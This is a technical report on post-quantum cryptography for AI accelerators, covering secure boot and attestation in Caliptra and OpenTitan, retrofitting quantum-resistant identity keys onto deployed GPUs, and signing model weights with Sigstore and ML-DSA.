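NVIDIA's cuPQC library lets developers run post-quantum algorithms on its GPUs, but it doesn't change how the driver and firmware agree on keys. In principle, a developer could use it to add another layer of encryption. A program in the GPU's protected memory would generate an ML-KEM key pair, and the CPU would use the public key to set up an extra AES key for the weights. An operator who later broke the normal session would find the weights still encrypted. The program would need random numbers generated on the GPU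 itself, because an operator who decrypted the recorded session could read any sent from the CPU.

**GPU-to-GPU traffic.** Large models run on several GPUs that constantly exchange data. Hopper GPUs don't encrypt this traffic, so an operator who can tap the links between them can read it without a quantum computer. Blackwell systems can encrypt it among up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a newer system, Vera Rubin NVL72, that extends this protection to a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The encryption protects recorded traffic from later decryption only if the chips agree on their keys in a way that resists quantum attack.

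**Data centre to data centre.** Google said in 2022 that it had added post-quantum key exchange to the protocol that protects traffic between its servers. Other companies can buy similar protection for IPsec, a protocol that encrypts all traffic between two sites. Cloudflare's IPsec service supports hybrid ML-KEM and works with Cisco and Fortinet equipment, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*.

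For a fixed link between two buildings, the owner can also avoid public-key cryptography. MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet links, can use a secret key that staff install at both ends. If that key is random and 256 bits long, a quantum computer could not practically break the encryption. Installing keys this way becomes unwieldy for thousands of machines, but an AI company that regularly copies weights between a few sites could do it without waiting for new chips.

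## How can a new AI chip start up and prove its identity without RSA or elliptic curves?

A new chip can check its firmware with a hash-based or ML-DSA signature and sign its attestation reports with ML-DSA. Caliptra, an open design for a hardware root of trust, already includes the parts for both. A root of trust is the part of a chip whose code and keys nobody can change, and all later checks depend on it. The extra circuits are tiny compared with an AI chip, and the new algorithms probably add less than a millisecond to start-up. But neither NVIDIA nor AMD appears to have announced post-quantum start-up or attestation for its newest GPUs.

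AMD, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and other partners develop Caliptra, and version 1.0 is already in commercial data-centre chips, according to Saarinen's *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks*. Early versions could check LMS signatures on firmware. Version 2.0 added hardware for ML-DSA-87 in October 2024, and version 2.1 added ML-KEM-1024 a year later, according to *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026).

### What the read-only code checks

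Caliptra is a small block inside a larger chip. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find firmware flaws, describes Caliptra's three firmware stages: permanent read-only code (the ROM), a small piece called First Mutable Code, and the Runtime. The maker can update the last two but not the ROM.

An ML-DSA-87 public key takes up 2,592 bytes, which is a lot to burn into fuses. Caliptra's fuses hold only a 48-byte hash, and the keys and signatures arrive with the firmware in a block of about 16.6 kilobytes. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the ROM specification from the group that maintains the design, sets out the checks:

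1. The firmware file contains two lists, one with hashes of the maker's elliptic-curve keys and one with hashes of its post-quantum keys. The ROM hashes both lists together and compares the result with the fuses.
2. The file also contains one full public key from each list. The ROM checks each key against its hash and reads another set of fuses to make sure that the maker hasn't revoked it.
3. The ROM verifies two signatures on a short header, one using P-384 and the other using either LMS or ML-DSA-87. Both must be valid.
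4. It repeats the process with a pair of signatures from the chip's owner, such as a cloud company.
5. The header contains the hash of a table of contents, which in turn contains the hashes of the two firmware stages. The ROM recomputes all of these, so four signatures are enough for firmware of any size.
6. The firmware's security version must be at least as high as the one in the fuses. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw.

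The lists can hold four P-384 keys and either four ML-DSA keys or 32 LMS keys. Spare keys appear only as hashes, so even an attacker with a quantum computer can't start computing a spare private key until the maker first uses that key.

Engineers can also open a debugging port on a finished chip, which would be an easy way to bypass secure boot if the port were unprotected. Caliptra 2.1 therefore sends the engineer a random number and opens the port only if the reply carries valid P-384 and ML-DSA-87 signatures.

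### One secret, two identities

At manufacture, each Caliptra chip gets a random 512-bit number called the Unique Device Secret. All its identity keys come from this secret through HMAC, a keyed hash function, which Shor's algorithm doesn't break. The method is known as DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), and Caliptra applies it in layers:

1. The ROM derives an intermediate value from the device secret, and from that value it derives a P-384 key pair and an ML-DSA-87 key pair. These are the chip's permanent identity. The ROM then erases its working copy of the device secret.
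2. It mixes in a random number that the owner has programmed into the chip, and derives a second set of key pairs. Someone who copied the device secret at the factory wouldn't know these keys.
3. It mixes in hashes of the security settings, the signers' public keys and the First Mutable Code, and derives a third set. Altered firmware therefore ends up with different keys.

At each new layer, the previous P-384 key signs a certificate for the new P-384 key, and the previous ML-DSA key does the same for the new ML-DSA key. The ROM then erases the previous private keys. The chip now has two separate certificate chains that share an underlying secret.

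During manufacture, the ROM can produce a certificate request for each permanent key to connect these chains to the factory. The buffer is 512 bytes for the P-384 request and 7,680 bytes for the ML-DSA request. The maker has to sign the ML-DSA certificate with its own post-quantum key, or a forger could attack the chain at that signature.

Caliptra saves space by storing a 32-byte seed instead of a 4,896-byte ML-DSA private key. It regenerates the key from the seed when it needs to sign.

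### What the verifier receives

As with today's GPUs, the verifier sends a random number and gets back a certificate chain and a signed report, but the messages are much larger. SPDM, the protocol that carries them, has been able to split large messages since version 1.2. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025) explains that version 1.4 supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and gives each signature algorithm its own bank of up to eight certificate chains. A chip can therefore hold both an old and a new identity.

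SPDM 1.4 doesn't support hybrid signatures, so the two sides must agree on one signature algorithm. A verifier that still accepts ECDSA alone therefore gains nothing from ML-DSA. Caliptra's secure boot is stricter because the ROM always requires both a classical and a post-quantum signature. A verifier could come close to this by running SPDM twice, once with each algorithm, and requiring a valid report each time.

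To set up an encrypted session, the driver and the GPU agree on a key with ML-KEM. The GPU signs the exchange with ML-DSA, which stops the operator from inserting its own machine between them. The GPU therefore needs both algorithms, and Caliptra has had hardware for both only since version 2.1.

Servers often have a separate security chip, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records what software the machine has loaded. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind TPMs, has announced a version of its standard with ML-KEM keys for proving that a TPM is genuine and ML-DSA keys for signing reports (*New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks*, 2026). A companion *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* accommodates the larger messages.

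Trusted Computing Group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026) defines a TPM as "PQC-ready" if it meets version 1.07 of that profile, and as "PQC-upgradeable" if a quantum-resistant update process can bring it up to that level. In August 2026 the group was still preparing to certify such TPMs. A PQC-ready TPM doesn't make the GPUs in the same server any safer.

Other device standards need similar changes. *Proposed Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Amendment to 802.1AR-2018* (Fedorkow, Micciche and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding ML-DSA to the IEEE standard for the identity certificates of network equipment.

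### Chip area and start-up time

Adams Bridge is Caliptra's hardware for ML-DSA and ML-KEM. *Adams Bridge Accelerator* (Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues, 2026) gives times for a 5-nanometre version running at 600 MHz. The cycle counts below follow from those times.

| Operation | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA: generate keys | 26 µs | 15,600 |
| ML-DSA: sign | 61 µs | 36,600 |
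| ML-DSA: verify | 31 µs | 18,600 |
| ML-KEM: generate keys | 11 µs | 6,600 |
| ML-KEM: create ciphertext | 14 µs | 8,400 |
| ML-KEM: recover secret | 20 µs | 12,000 |

CHIPS Alliance doesn't seem to have published a boot time for Caliptra, but these figures allow an estimate. With ML-DSA selected, the ROM generates three ML-DSA key pairs, signs two certificates and verifies four signatures, two on the firmware and two on its own certificates. These operations would take about 0.4 milliseconds, including the time to regenerate keys before signing. If the 61 microseconds cover only one signing attempt, the average of 3.85 attempts per signature raises the total to about 0.7 milliseconds. Self-tests would add a little more, but the delay would be unnoticeable because a server takes minutes to start.

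The hardware is small too. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) reports that Adams Bridge takes up about 1.17 million gate equivalents. At four transistors per gate, that is 4.7 million transistors, or about 0.002% of the 208 billion in a Blackwell GPU.

Hash-based signatures can take longer to check. Saarinen (2024) reports that a small embedded processor takes 83 million cycles to verify one SLH-DSA signature in software, or 0.8 seconds at 100 MHz. A dedicated accelerator took 441,000 cycles, or 4.4 milliseconds at the same clock speed. These figures are for a version of SLH-DSA designed for fast signing. The 128s version verifies faster because it has fewer layers of trees.

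### Hash-based or lattice signatures in the ROM

OpenTitan, another open root-of-trust project, put the hash-based signature scheme SPHINCS+ into the ROM of the first "Earl Grey" chips. Those chips came back from the factory in early 2024, months before NIST standardized the scheme as SLH-DSA (*Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*). lowRISC, the non-profit company that runs the project, says the verification code in the first production chips complies with the final standard.

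SLH-DSA public keys are small enough to store conveniently on the chip. Each takes up 40 bytes of permanent storage, compared with 68 for a P-256 key, according to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. A setting stored with the key can select a variant with shorter signatures, but that variant limits each key to about a million signatures.

OpenTitan has since moved towards lattices. Its *Secure Boot* now describes a ROM that requires both ECDSA on P-256 and ML-DSA-87. The documentation doesn't give a reason, but the NSA's list of approved algorithms includes ML-DSA and LMS but not SLH-DSA. ML-DSA also lets a chip use the same hardware for start-up and attestation.

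| | LMS in Caliptra | ML-DSA-87 in Caliptra | SLH-DSA-128s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | 48 bytes | 2,592 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Signature | 1,620 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 7,856 bytes |
| Signatures per key | 32,768 | No practical limit | No practical limit |
| Signer must track used keys | Yes | No | No |
| Security depends on | Hash functions | Structured lattices | Hash functions |

LMS looks like the better setting for start-up in Caliptra. A chip maker releases far fewer than 32,768 firmware versions. Also, a chip sold in 2027 may still be running in the late 2030s, and by then someone may have improved Anthropic's quantum attack on structured lattices. Poschmann of PQShield similarly argues for using mature algorithms like LMS and XMSS in ROM code, because it can't be changed.

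ML-DSA remains the practical option for attestation, where the chip has to sign. If someone breaks ML-DSA, verifiers can stop accepting it, but the ROM will keep accepting the signature schemes its designers built in.

### Two algorithms and room for a third

Caliptra and OpenTitan both keep elliptic-curve signatures alongside the new ones. In Caliptra, the elliptic-curve signature adds only 96 bytes. Like X25519 in a hybrid key exchange, it helps against coding mistakes and attacks that run on ordinary computers, but not against quantum attacks. OpenTitan's choice of P-256 may also prove a poor one if the rumours about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are right. A manufacturer can switch off the ML-DSA check in OpenTitan's permanent settings, which leaves the first updatable stage dependent on P-256 alone.

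Adding a third algorithm later is hard. Caliptra's fuses select either LMS or ML-DSA, and another option would need a new ROM and therefore a new chip. The First Mutable Code could check later firmware with a newer algorithm, but the ROM would still accept any First Mutable Code with valid signatures under the old algorithms. Updated firmware could also derive a new type of identity key pair, but an older key would have to certify it, because the ROM has already erased the secrets behind the permanent identity.

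On 2 December, the NSA (2026) told operators and suppliers of classified and military systems to prioritize quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust, because these "may be difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". It also asked for spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. Larger message buffers and a general-purpose hash engine would cost little and could serve almost any future scheme, as long as the code that uses them can be updated.

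### Power measurements and glitches

A data-centre operator who wants to forge reports might find it easier to extract the signing key from the chip than to break ML-DSA. A chip's power consumption depends slightly on the numbers it processes, so an attacker can work out the key by measuring power over many signatures, which is called a side-channel attack. The danger is mainly to attestation, because checking a firmware signature involves no secrets.

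Karabulut and Azarderakhsh (2025) published the first such attack on Adams Bridge. Using about 10,000 power measurements, they recovered secret keys from an early version of the design running on a programmable test chip. Measurements on a GPU that draws a thousand watts would be much noisier.

The usual defence is masking, which splits every secret number into random shares. With a modulus of 97, for example, a chip could store 7 as 60 and 44, which add up to 104 and leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 97. Neither share reveals anything alone, and the chip picks new shares each time. Masking a whole ML-DSA signature takes more circuitry and time, so Adams Bridge masks only some steps. In one important calculation, it masks the first stage, then combines the shares and relies on varying the order of the remaining steps to protect them.

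Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues report that tests with up to a million measurements found no simple leakage in the critical parts of the design. But they work at Microsoft, which helped build it, and outside researchers are less satisfied. Saarinen's talk covers ways around the partial masking, and *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* cites his finding that the initial release doesn't split the key itself into shares. Stronger protection looks practical, since lowRISC chose hardware extensions for OpenTitan with which masking adds less than 30% to the running time.

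Caliptra's layers limit what an attacker can measure. The operator can request as many reports as they like, but the key that signs them is specific to that chip and its firmware. The ROM uses the permanent key only once per full restart, to certify the next key, and then erases it. At five minutes per restart, 10,000 measurements of the permanent key would take about five weeks.

Secure boot is more exposed to fault attacks, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the chip's voltage or clock to make it skip an instruction, such as the one that rejects a bad signature. Caliptra's ML-DSA check returns one 32-bit pattern for success and the same pattern with every bit inverted for failure. An attacker would have to flip all 32 bits to turn a failure into a success, which is presumably why the designers chose these values.

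Ordinary software bugs may be a greater risk than either kind of attack. *Mjolnir* counts more than 100 commands that the rest of the chip can send to Caliptra's Runtime, which must check whether each sender is allowed to use them. Post-quantum signatures would not have prevented the software attack on AMD's Milan processors.

### What chipmakers have announced

| Product | Post-quantum start-up | Post-quantum attestation |
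|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | No announcement found | No announcement found |
| AMD Instinct MI400 GPUs | No announcement found | No announcement found |
| AMD EPYC 9006 CPUs | LMS, through Caliptra | Not stated |
| Intel CPUs | "Post-quantum ready" microcode checks | Not stated |
| Google's OpenTitan chips | SLH-DSA with ECDSA | Not stated |
| Google TPUs | Unclear | Unclear |
| Chinese AI chips | Unclear | Unclear |

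NVIDIA's description of hardware attestation for Vera Rubin, its newest platform, does not mention post-quantum algorithms. According to Converge Digest, NVIDIA's BlueField-4 networking processor attests through SPDM 1.1. SPDM had no post-quantum signatures until version 1.4. NVIDIA helps develop Caliptra, so it has ready access to a suitable design.

AMD (2026) promotes secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs for its MI400 series, also without mentioning post-quantum cryptography. AMD is further along with its server CPUs, listing "Integrated Caliptra" for the EPYC 9006 generation and describing its post-quantum support as "LMS only". LMS can protect the CPU's firmware but is poorly suited to signing attestation reports, so these CPUs probably still use elliptic curves for attestation.

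Intel (2026) says it was the first chip vendor to make memory encryption and the authentication of microcode (a processor's lowest-level updatable code) quantum-safe in client and server platforms. Memory encryption is symmetric, so the microcode check is the more significant change. For the rest of the platform, Intel's Ronak Singhal called post-quantum resilience a goal for "the coming years" (StorageNewsletter, 2025).

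Google planned to use OpenTitan chips in its servers and Chromebooks, according to heise online's *Open and quantum-safe RISC-V security chip OpenTitan for Chromebooks* (2025). An OpenTitan chip on a server's motherboard could protect the server's firmware, but that wouldn't show how Google's AI chips, called TPUs, check their own firmware or sign reports.

Chinese makers such as Huawei may use different post-quantum algorithms. SPDM has supported China's national algorithms since version 1.2, but their signature scheme, SM2, uses elliptic curves, so Shor's algorithm would break it too. China began choosing its own post-quantum algorithms in 2025, but the DMTF's list for SPDM 1.4 contains only NIST's. A chip that proves its identity with a Chinese post-quantum algorithm would therefore need another revision of SPDM or a different protocol.

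## What can be done about AI chips already in service?

Updates can limit the damage to AI chips already in service, but they can't change the permanent code that decides which firmware a chip accepts. If that code relies on RSA or elliptic curves, an attacker who breaks the manufacturer's signing key can replace any check added later.

The most useful update would give each chip a post-quantum identity key and register that key with the manufacturer. This has to happen before a CRQC exists, because afterwards the manufacturer couldn't tell a genuine chip's request from a forged one. Chipmakers had shipped roughly 16 to 19 million AI accelerators of the main types by the end of 2025, and some will still be running in the 2030s.

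### What is permanent and what can change

The relevant permanent parts of a chip are the read-only code that checks the first piece of firmware, the fused hash of the manufacturer's public key, and the fused secret behind the chip's own identity. Ounsworth (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, proposed the name "trust now, forge later" for the kind of risk such keys create.

A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back, so a manufacturer can't write a new key's hash over the old one. NVIDIA's secure-boot guide for Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other devices, gives the example of a fuse with the value 1. It can become 3 or 5, but not 4, because 4 would require clearing the last bit. Jetson chips also block most fuse changes once the owner locks the chip for production use.

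Much of the other firmware on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs is easy to replace. Gu and colleagues found that the programs managing the H100 usually come with the driver. A driver update could therefore change how the GPU sets up encrypted sessions, and perhaps how it signs reports.

Some chips have room for extra keys. Jetson Thor has 16 key slots, all covered by a single fused hash, so the owner has to choose every key before burning the fuse. NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File* lists the hash-based scheme XMSS as an option alongside RSA and elliptic curves, and an example in NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* puts XMSS keys in the last four slots. The chip accepts firmware signed with any of the 16 keys, so the XMSS keys don't prevent forgery until the owner revokes every RSA and elliptic-curve key. Only the first 15 keys can be revoked, so the sixteenth should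 use XMSS from the start. It isn't publicly clear whether the H100 or Blackwell has similar slots.

Servers keep the keys for checking their own start-up software in rewritable storage, so these keys are much easier to replace. NVIDIA is moving its network cards from a 2011 Microsoft certificate authority to a 2023 one (NVIDIA, 2026). Owners have to update the server's list of trusted authorities, or the server may block the card's start-up code.

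### One chip's key or the manufacturer's

The damage depends on which private key an attacker recovers. For an H100, the main possibilities are:

| Private key | What an attacker could do with it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU's Attestation Key | Forge that GPU's reports for one firmware version | One GPU |
| One GPU's Device Identity Key | Forge that GPU's reports for any firmware version | One GPU |
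| A key in NVIDIA's certificate chain | Certify any number of fake GPUs | Up to a whole generation or more |
| NVIDIA's firmware-signing key | Make real GPUs accept forged firmware | Probably a whole generation |

*AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) cites a company disclosure that NVIDIA had shipped four million Hopper GPUs outside China by October 2025. A superconducting CRQC might need about an hour and a half to recover one P-384 key. At that speed, one machine would take almost 700 years to break the device key of every one of those GPUs, but only an hour and a half to break a key in the certificate chain. Breaking the RSA key used to sign firmware would take a little over two weeks. Even a month on a slower machine would average less than a second per Hopper GPU.

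A data-centre operator who wants to steal a model may need only one device key. The operator could use it to make ordinary software look like a genuine GPU, and a key service might then release the weights. NVIDIA can revoke that GPU's certificate, but only if someone notices the forgery.

The manufacturer can repair the certificate chain without changing the chips. It could reissue each device's certificate with an ML-DSA signature, and verifiers could stop accepting the old chain. The device keys would still use elliptic curves, but an attacker would have to break them one at a time. A customer who always rents the same GPUs could get a similar benefit by keeping a list of those chips' public keys.

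Revocation alone is a cruder fix. NVIDIA certifies the security chips in some of its switches through separate authorities for its manufacturing sites. Revoking one of these authorities would also invalidate the genuine chips it had certified.

The firmware-signing key has no comparable fix, because the chip itself checks the signature.

### New identity keys for old chips

A manufacturer could give an old chip a post-quantum identity in four steps:

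1. A firmware update makes the chip derive an ML-DSA key pair from its fused secret.
2. The chip sends the new public key to the manufacturer in a report signed with its old elliptic-curve key.
3. The manufacturer checks the report and issues a certificate with its own ML-DSA signature.
4. After a set date, verifiers accept only reports signed with the new keys.

The second step is safe only while nobody can forge elliptic-curve signatures. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found affect P-384, there may be less time to complete it than the hardware forecasts suggest. No manufacturer appears to have announced such a programme for AI chips.

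An attacker with the firmware-signing key might still load forged firmware onto a chip and read out its new private key. The permanent hardware can defend against this, as in Caliptra, by mixing a hash of the firmware into the secret before passing it to the firmware. AMD used a similar property to contain a permanent flaw in its Milan processors, according to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026). Those chips derive different keys for different firmware versions, so breaking into an old version doesn't reveal the keys for newer ones. The H100 also mixes firmware hashes into its Attestation Key, but it isn't publicly known whether forged firmware could interfere before that step.

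This defence makes updates harder, because new firmware also gets a new key. Once a CRQC exists, the chip can't safely use its elliptic-curve key to register a replacement. The manufacturer would have to freeze the firmware stage that holds the new identity and have it certify the keys of later stages. *T-Edge* (2024) notes that if someone extracts the fused secret itself, revocation is infeasible unless the designers left spare room in the fuses.

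### Secrets shared with the manufacturer

A chip can also prove its identity with a symmetric key it shares with the manufacturer, and Shor's algorithm doesn't help a forger fake this proof. The manufacturer sends a random number, the chip returns a keyed hash of it, and the manufacturer checks the answer.

However, the manufacturer needs a copy of each chip's secret. If it didn't keep one at the factory, the chip would have to send one, encrypted with ML-KEM, while the chip's old signature can still be trusted. Customers would depend on the manufacturer for every check, and anyone who stole the database of secrets could impersonate every chip in it.

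Sharing one secret among many chips is riskier still. According to NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key Provisioning*, Tegra chips contain 64 AES keys in read-only memory, and device makers can use 46 of them to protect firmware and fuse data in their factories. An attacker who extracted one of these keys might be able to use it against other Tegra devices.

A symmetric key can also be vulnerable because of how it was delivered. NVIDIA's *Factory Secure Key and Expansion Key Provisioning* tells Jetson customers to generate a one-time RSA key pair when requesting their factory key, presumably so that NVIDIA can encrypt the reply. If so, someone who recorded the reply could decrypt it with a CRQC and obtain the factory key.

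### Later boot checks and external modules

NVIDIA could update the H100's firmware so that each stage checks the next with LMS or ML-DSA. This would achieve little on its own, because an attacker with the RSA key could replace the stage that contains the new check. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) therefore calls for a post-quantum signature on the first code that runs.

A separate security chip on the board can help. Some H100 systems use Microchip's CEC1736, which checks the firmware of the GPU's security processor. The processor's own read-only code then checks the firmware again. Microchip says the CEC1736 can also monitor the connection to the flash memory that stores firmware.

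Existing modules can be vulnerable too. Those in NVIDIA's GB200 switch systems sign their reports with P-384, according to NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View*. Microchip's newer TS1800 controller has hardware for ML-DSA, ML-KEM and LMS signature verification, but adding it to an existing board would probably mean a redesign.

A post-quantum module wouldn't cover all of the H100's firmware. The driver loads some of it later from the server's memory, so the security processor would need its own post-quantum check for that firmware. An operator with physical access might also bypass the module, leaving only the GPU's old signature check. The module can therefore protect an honest owner from remote attackers, but gives a customer little protection from a dishonest operator.

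### Isolation and replacement

Owners who run their own models on their GPUs can do some of the checking outside the GPU. A server can verify a post-quantum signature on each driver package before installing it. Owners can also keep the baseboard management controller, a small computer for administering the server remotely, off outside networks. Gu and colleagues list this controller among the routes to a GPU's settings. But isolation doesn't help customers who rent the GPU, because its operator already has access.

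Replacement solves the problem only if the new chip uses post-quantum cryptography for start-up and attestation, which neither NVIDIA nor AMD appears to have announced for its newest GPUs. The NSA tells operators of national security systems to plan to replace hardware where necessary. According to *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026), organisations that recently deployed hardware security modules without post-quantum algorithms face a similar choice. They can upgrade the firmware if an upgrade exists, replace the device, or accept a delay in protection.

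Replacing these chips early would be expensive. NVIDIA earned about $100 billion from the four million Hopper GPUs it sold, or about $25,000 each. Most owners would do better to demand post-quantum support in their next purchase.

### How many chips are exposed?

The table combines disclosures and estimates collected by You and colleagues. The TPU, AMD and H20 totals are especially rough because they come partly from dividing spending or revenue by typical prices.

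| Chips | Approximate number shipped | Period |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper, outside China | 4 million | To October 2025 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, outside China | 3 million | To October 2025 |
| NVIDIA H20, made for China | 1.4 million | 2024 to spring 2025 |
| Google TPUs | 3 to 5 million | 2024–2025 |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 2.5 to 4 million | 2024–2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 1.25 million | 2024–2025 |
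| AMD Instinct | 0.7 million | 2024 to autumn 2025 |

If sales in 2026 only matched those of 2025, the total is now about 25 to 30 million. The figures leave out older chips such as NVIDIA's A100 and don't subtract retired ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are likely still in service.

AI chips typically last an estimated three to six years (You et al.). If a CRQC appears at the end of 2030, a six-year lifespan would leave most chips sold in 2025 exposed, along with any later ones that lack post-quantum protection. With a three-year lifespan, only chips sold from 2028 onwards would still be running. These are upper limits on the number of chips at risk, because it isn't clear how Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips check their firmware, and a forged attestation report does harm only where someone relies on it.

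### A 2025 accelerator and its second owner

Suppose a company installs a Blackwell GPU in mid-2025, uses it for six years and then sells it to a smaller cloud provider, which runs it for another four. Without a post-quantum update, the chip would be exposed for these periods:

| CRQC exists from | First owner, to mid-2031 | Second owner, to mid-2035 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 6 months | 4 years |
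| End of 2032 | None | 2.5 years |
| End of 2035 | None | None |
| End of 2040 | None | None |

A GPU's second owner bears most of the risk, but if a quantum computer able to break today's public-key cryptography appears at the end of 2030, only the first owner can register a new identity key in time. Buyers of used GPUs should therefore ask for a post-quantum certificate as part of the sale.

After the GPU is scrapped in 2035, someone who kept its certificate could still use a quantum computer to compute its private key and impersonate it. Verifiers therefore have to stop accepting the old certificates, even if no GPU of that generation is still running.

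### Second-hand and smuggled chips

Second-hand chips may miss updates because a new owner keeps an old driver or the manufacturer has ended support. The owner of a smuggled chip has more reason to avoid updates, because registering a new key could reveal the chip to the manufacturer. Anyone planning to forge attestation reports would also want to keep the old firmware.

Verifiers can deal with this by rejecting every chip that hasn't registered by the cut-off date. An unregistered chip could still run models, which limits how much the rule helps export controls, but a careful customer would no longer send it secret weights. The rule would also shut out honest buyers whose chips missed the deadline. The manufacturer could readmit those chips if it had kept a copy of their factory secrets, but a signature from the old elliptic-curve key would no longer be enough.

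## How should model weights, firmware and software be signed?

ML-DSA suits model weights and most other software because its signatures are tiny compared with the files and a publisher can sign any number of releases with one key. For firmware that a chip checks against a permanently stored key, LMS is a good choice if the manufacturer can reliably track which one-time keys it has used. If not, SLH-DSA or ML-DSA is safer. Older signatures can stay useful only if someone adds a post-quantum timestamp or a second signature before forgery becomes possible.

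Most tools for signing models and software packages still use elliptic curves. Many of them depend on Sigstore, a free public signing service that doesn't yet appear to have switched to ML-DSA.

### What a future forger could do

If a hospital checks a model's ECDSA signature and installs the model in 2026, its copy is still genuine even if someone breaks the publisher's key in 2034. To pass off a fake model, a forger needs a person or machine that still accepts the old key after the break.

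Update systems are the most direct target, since a computer that trusts the old key will install whatever the forger signs. In the July 2025 discussion where Ounsworth proposed the name "trust now, forge later", Uri Blumenthal doubted that anyone in 2035 would install firmware with a forged signature from 2025. Ounsworth replied that some devices last that long, including electronic passports, satellites and security modules on ten-year replacement cycles. Blumenthal's objection is stronger for phones and laptops, because their makers can usually replace the trusted key in time.

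A forger could also falsify a model's history by backdating signatures. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes signed claims about how a publisher trained a model, how well it scored on a test and whether its files are unchanged. In 2034, a forger could add a backdoor to a 2027 model, sign it with the publisher's recovered key and date the signature 2027. The publisher could also disown a genuine signature by claiming it was forged. Rejecting every old signature would stop the forgeries but also discard the genuine records, so old models need independent evidence of when the publisher signed them.

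### Signing a model step by step

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a standard format for model signatures. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents a free program that uses it. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

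1. The program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model reads). It can hash parts of a very large file separately to save time.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest. With a separate signature for each file, an attacker could mix genuine files from different versions.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with its own key or uses Sigstore's "keyless" method. For the keyless method, the publisher logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The program creates a temporary key pair, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the key to the account for about ten minutes.
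4. If the publisher used the keyless method, Sigstore records the signature in a public log to which it can only add entries. The publisher can watch this log for signatures it didn't make.
5. The user's program checks the signature, the signer's identity and the proof that the log contains the entry. It then hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with one of IBM's Granite models. After the signer deletes a settings file, the signature check fails.

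The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the files in between. For the same reason, users should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe, because the publisher may have signed a model that already contained a backdoor.

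### Where a few extra kilobytes matter

A version of Llama 3.1 in NVIDIA's model catalogue takes up 131.43 GB, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares post-quantum signature designs, and the largest signature file among them is 43.6 KB, about one three-millionth the size of the model.

The extra size matters more to the signing service, which has to issue certificates and store log entries for everyone. Conner, who works at Red Hat, built three prototypes:

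| Design | Certificate | Log entry | Complete signature file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigstore today | 750 bytes | 1.7 KB | 6.5 KB |
| ML-DSA added to the log's signatures | 750 bytes | 6.4 KB | 16.9 KB |
| ML-DSA added to every certificate | 7.9 KB | 19.3 KB | 43.6 KB |
| One ML-DSA signature for a batch of certificates | 550 bytes | 490 bytes per certificate, for a batch of 295 | 15.1 KB |

The batch design is the most compact, but signers have to wait for a batch to fill, and everyone who checks signatures needs new software. In all three designs, the publisher also has to sign the model itself with an ML-DSA key, because a forger could otherwise attack that signature.

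Small devices have a similar problem. They can store private keys as short seeds, as Caliptra does, but the IETF notes that they have to store certificates and trusted public keys in full.

### Which tools support post-quantum signatures

Sigstore's designers deliberately built in a single algorithm, ECDSA on P-256, the curve at the centre of the rumours about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes two years of work to make the algorithm replaceable, including trial versions of LMS and ML-DSA. Organisations that run their own copy of Sigstore can already experiment with post-quantum keys. Sigstore (2025) planned for the public service to wait for well-tested code in Go, the programming language it uses.

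The public log also won't accept entries with post-quantum signatures because they are too large, according to Hayden-IO in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*. *Simplicity through Transparency*, by Blauzvern, describes a newer design that avoids the storage problem by using a different kind of log entry.

| System | What it signs | Post-quantum support |
|---|---|---|
| model-signing 1.1.1 | Models | None documented; keys in security hardware must use P-256, P-384 or P-521 |
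| NVIDIA's NGC catalogue | All NVIDIA's own models since March 2025 | None mentioned |
| IBM's Granite models | Models, as an experimental feature | None mentioned |
| PyPI, Homebrew and Maven Central | Software packages, with Sigstore | Depends on Sigstore |
| Red Hat's OpenShift Pipelines | Container images | ML-DSA planned, but not for keyless signing |
| AWS's key-management service | Firmware, operating systems and applications | ML-DSA available |

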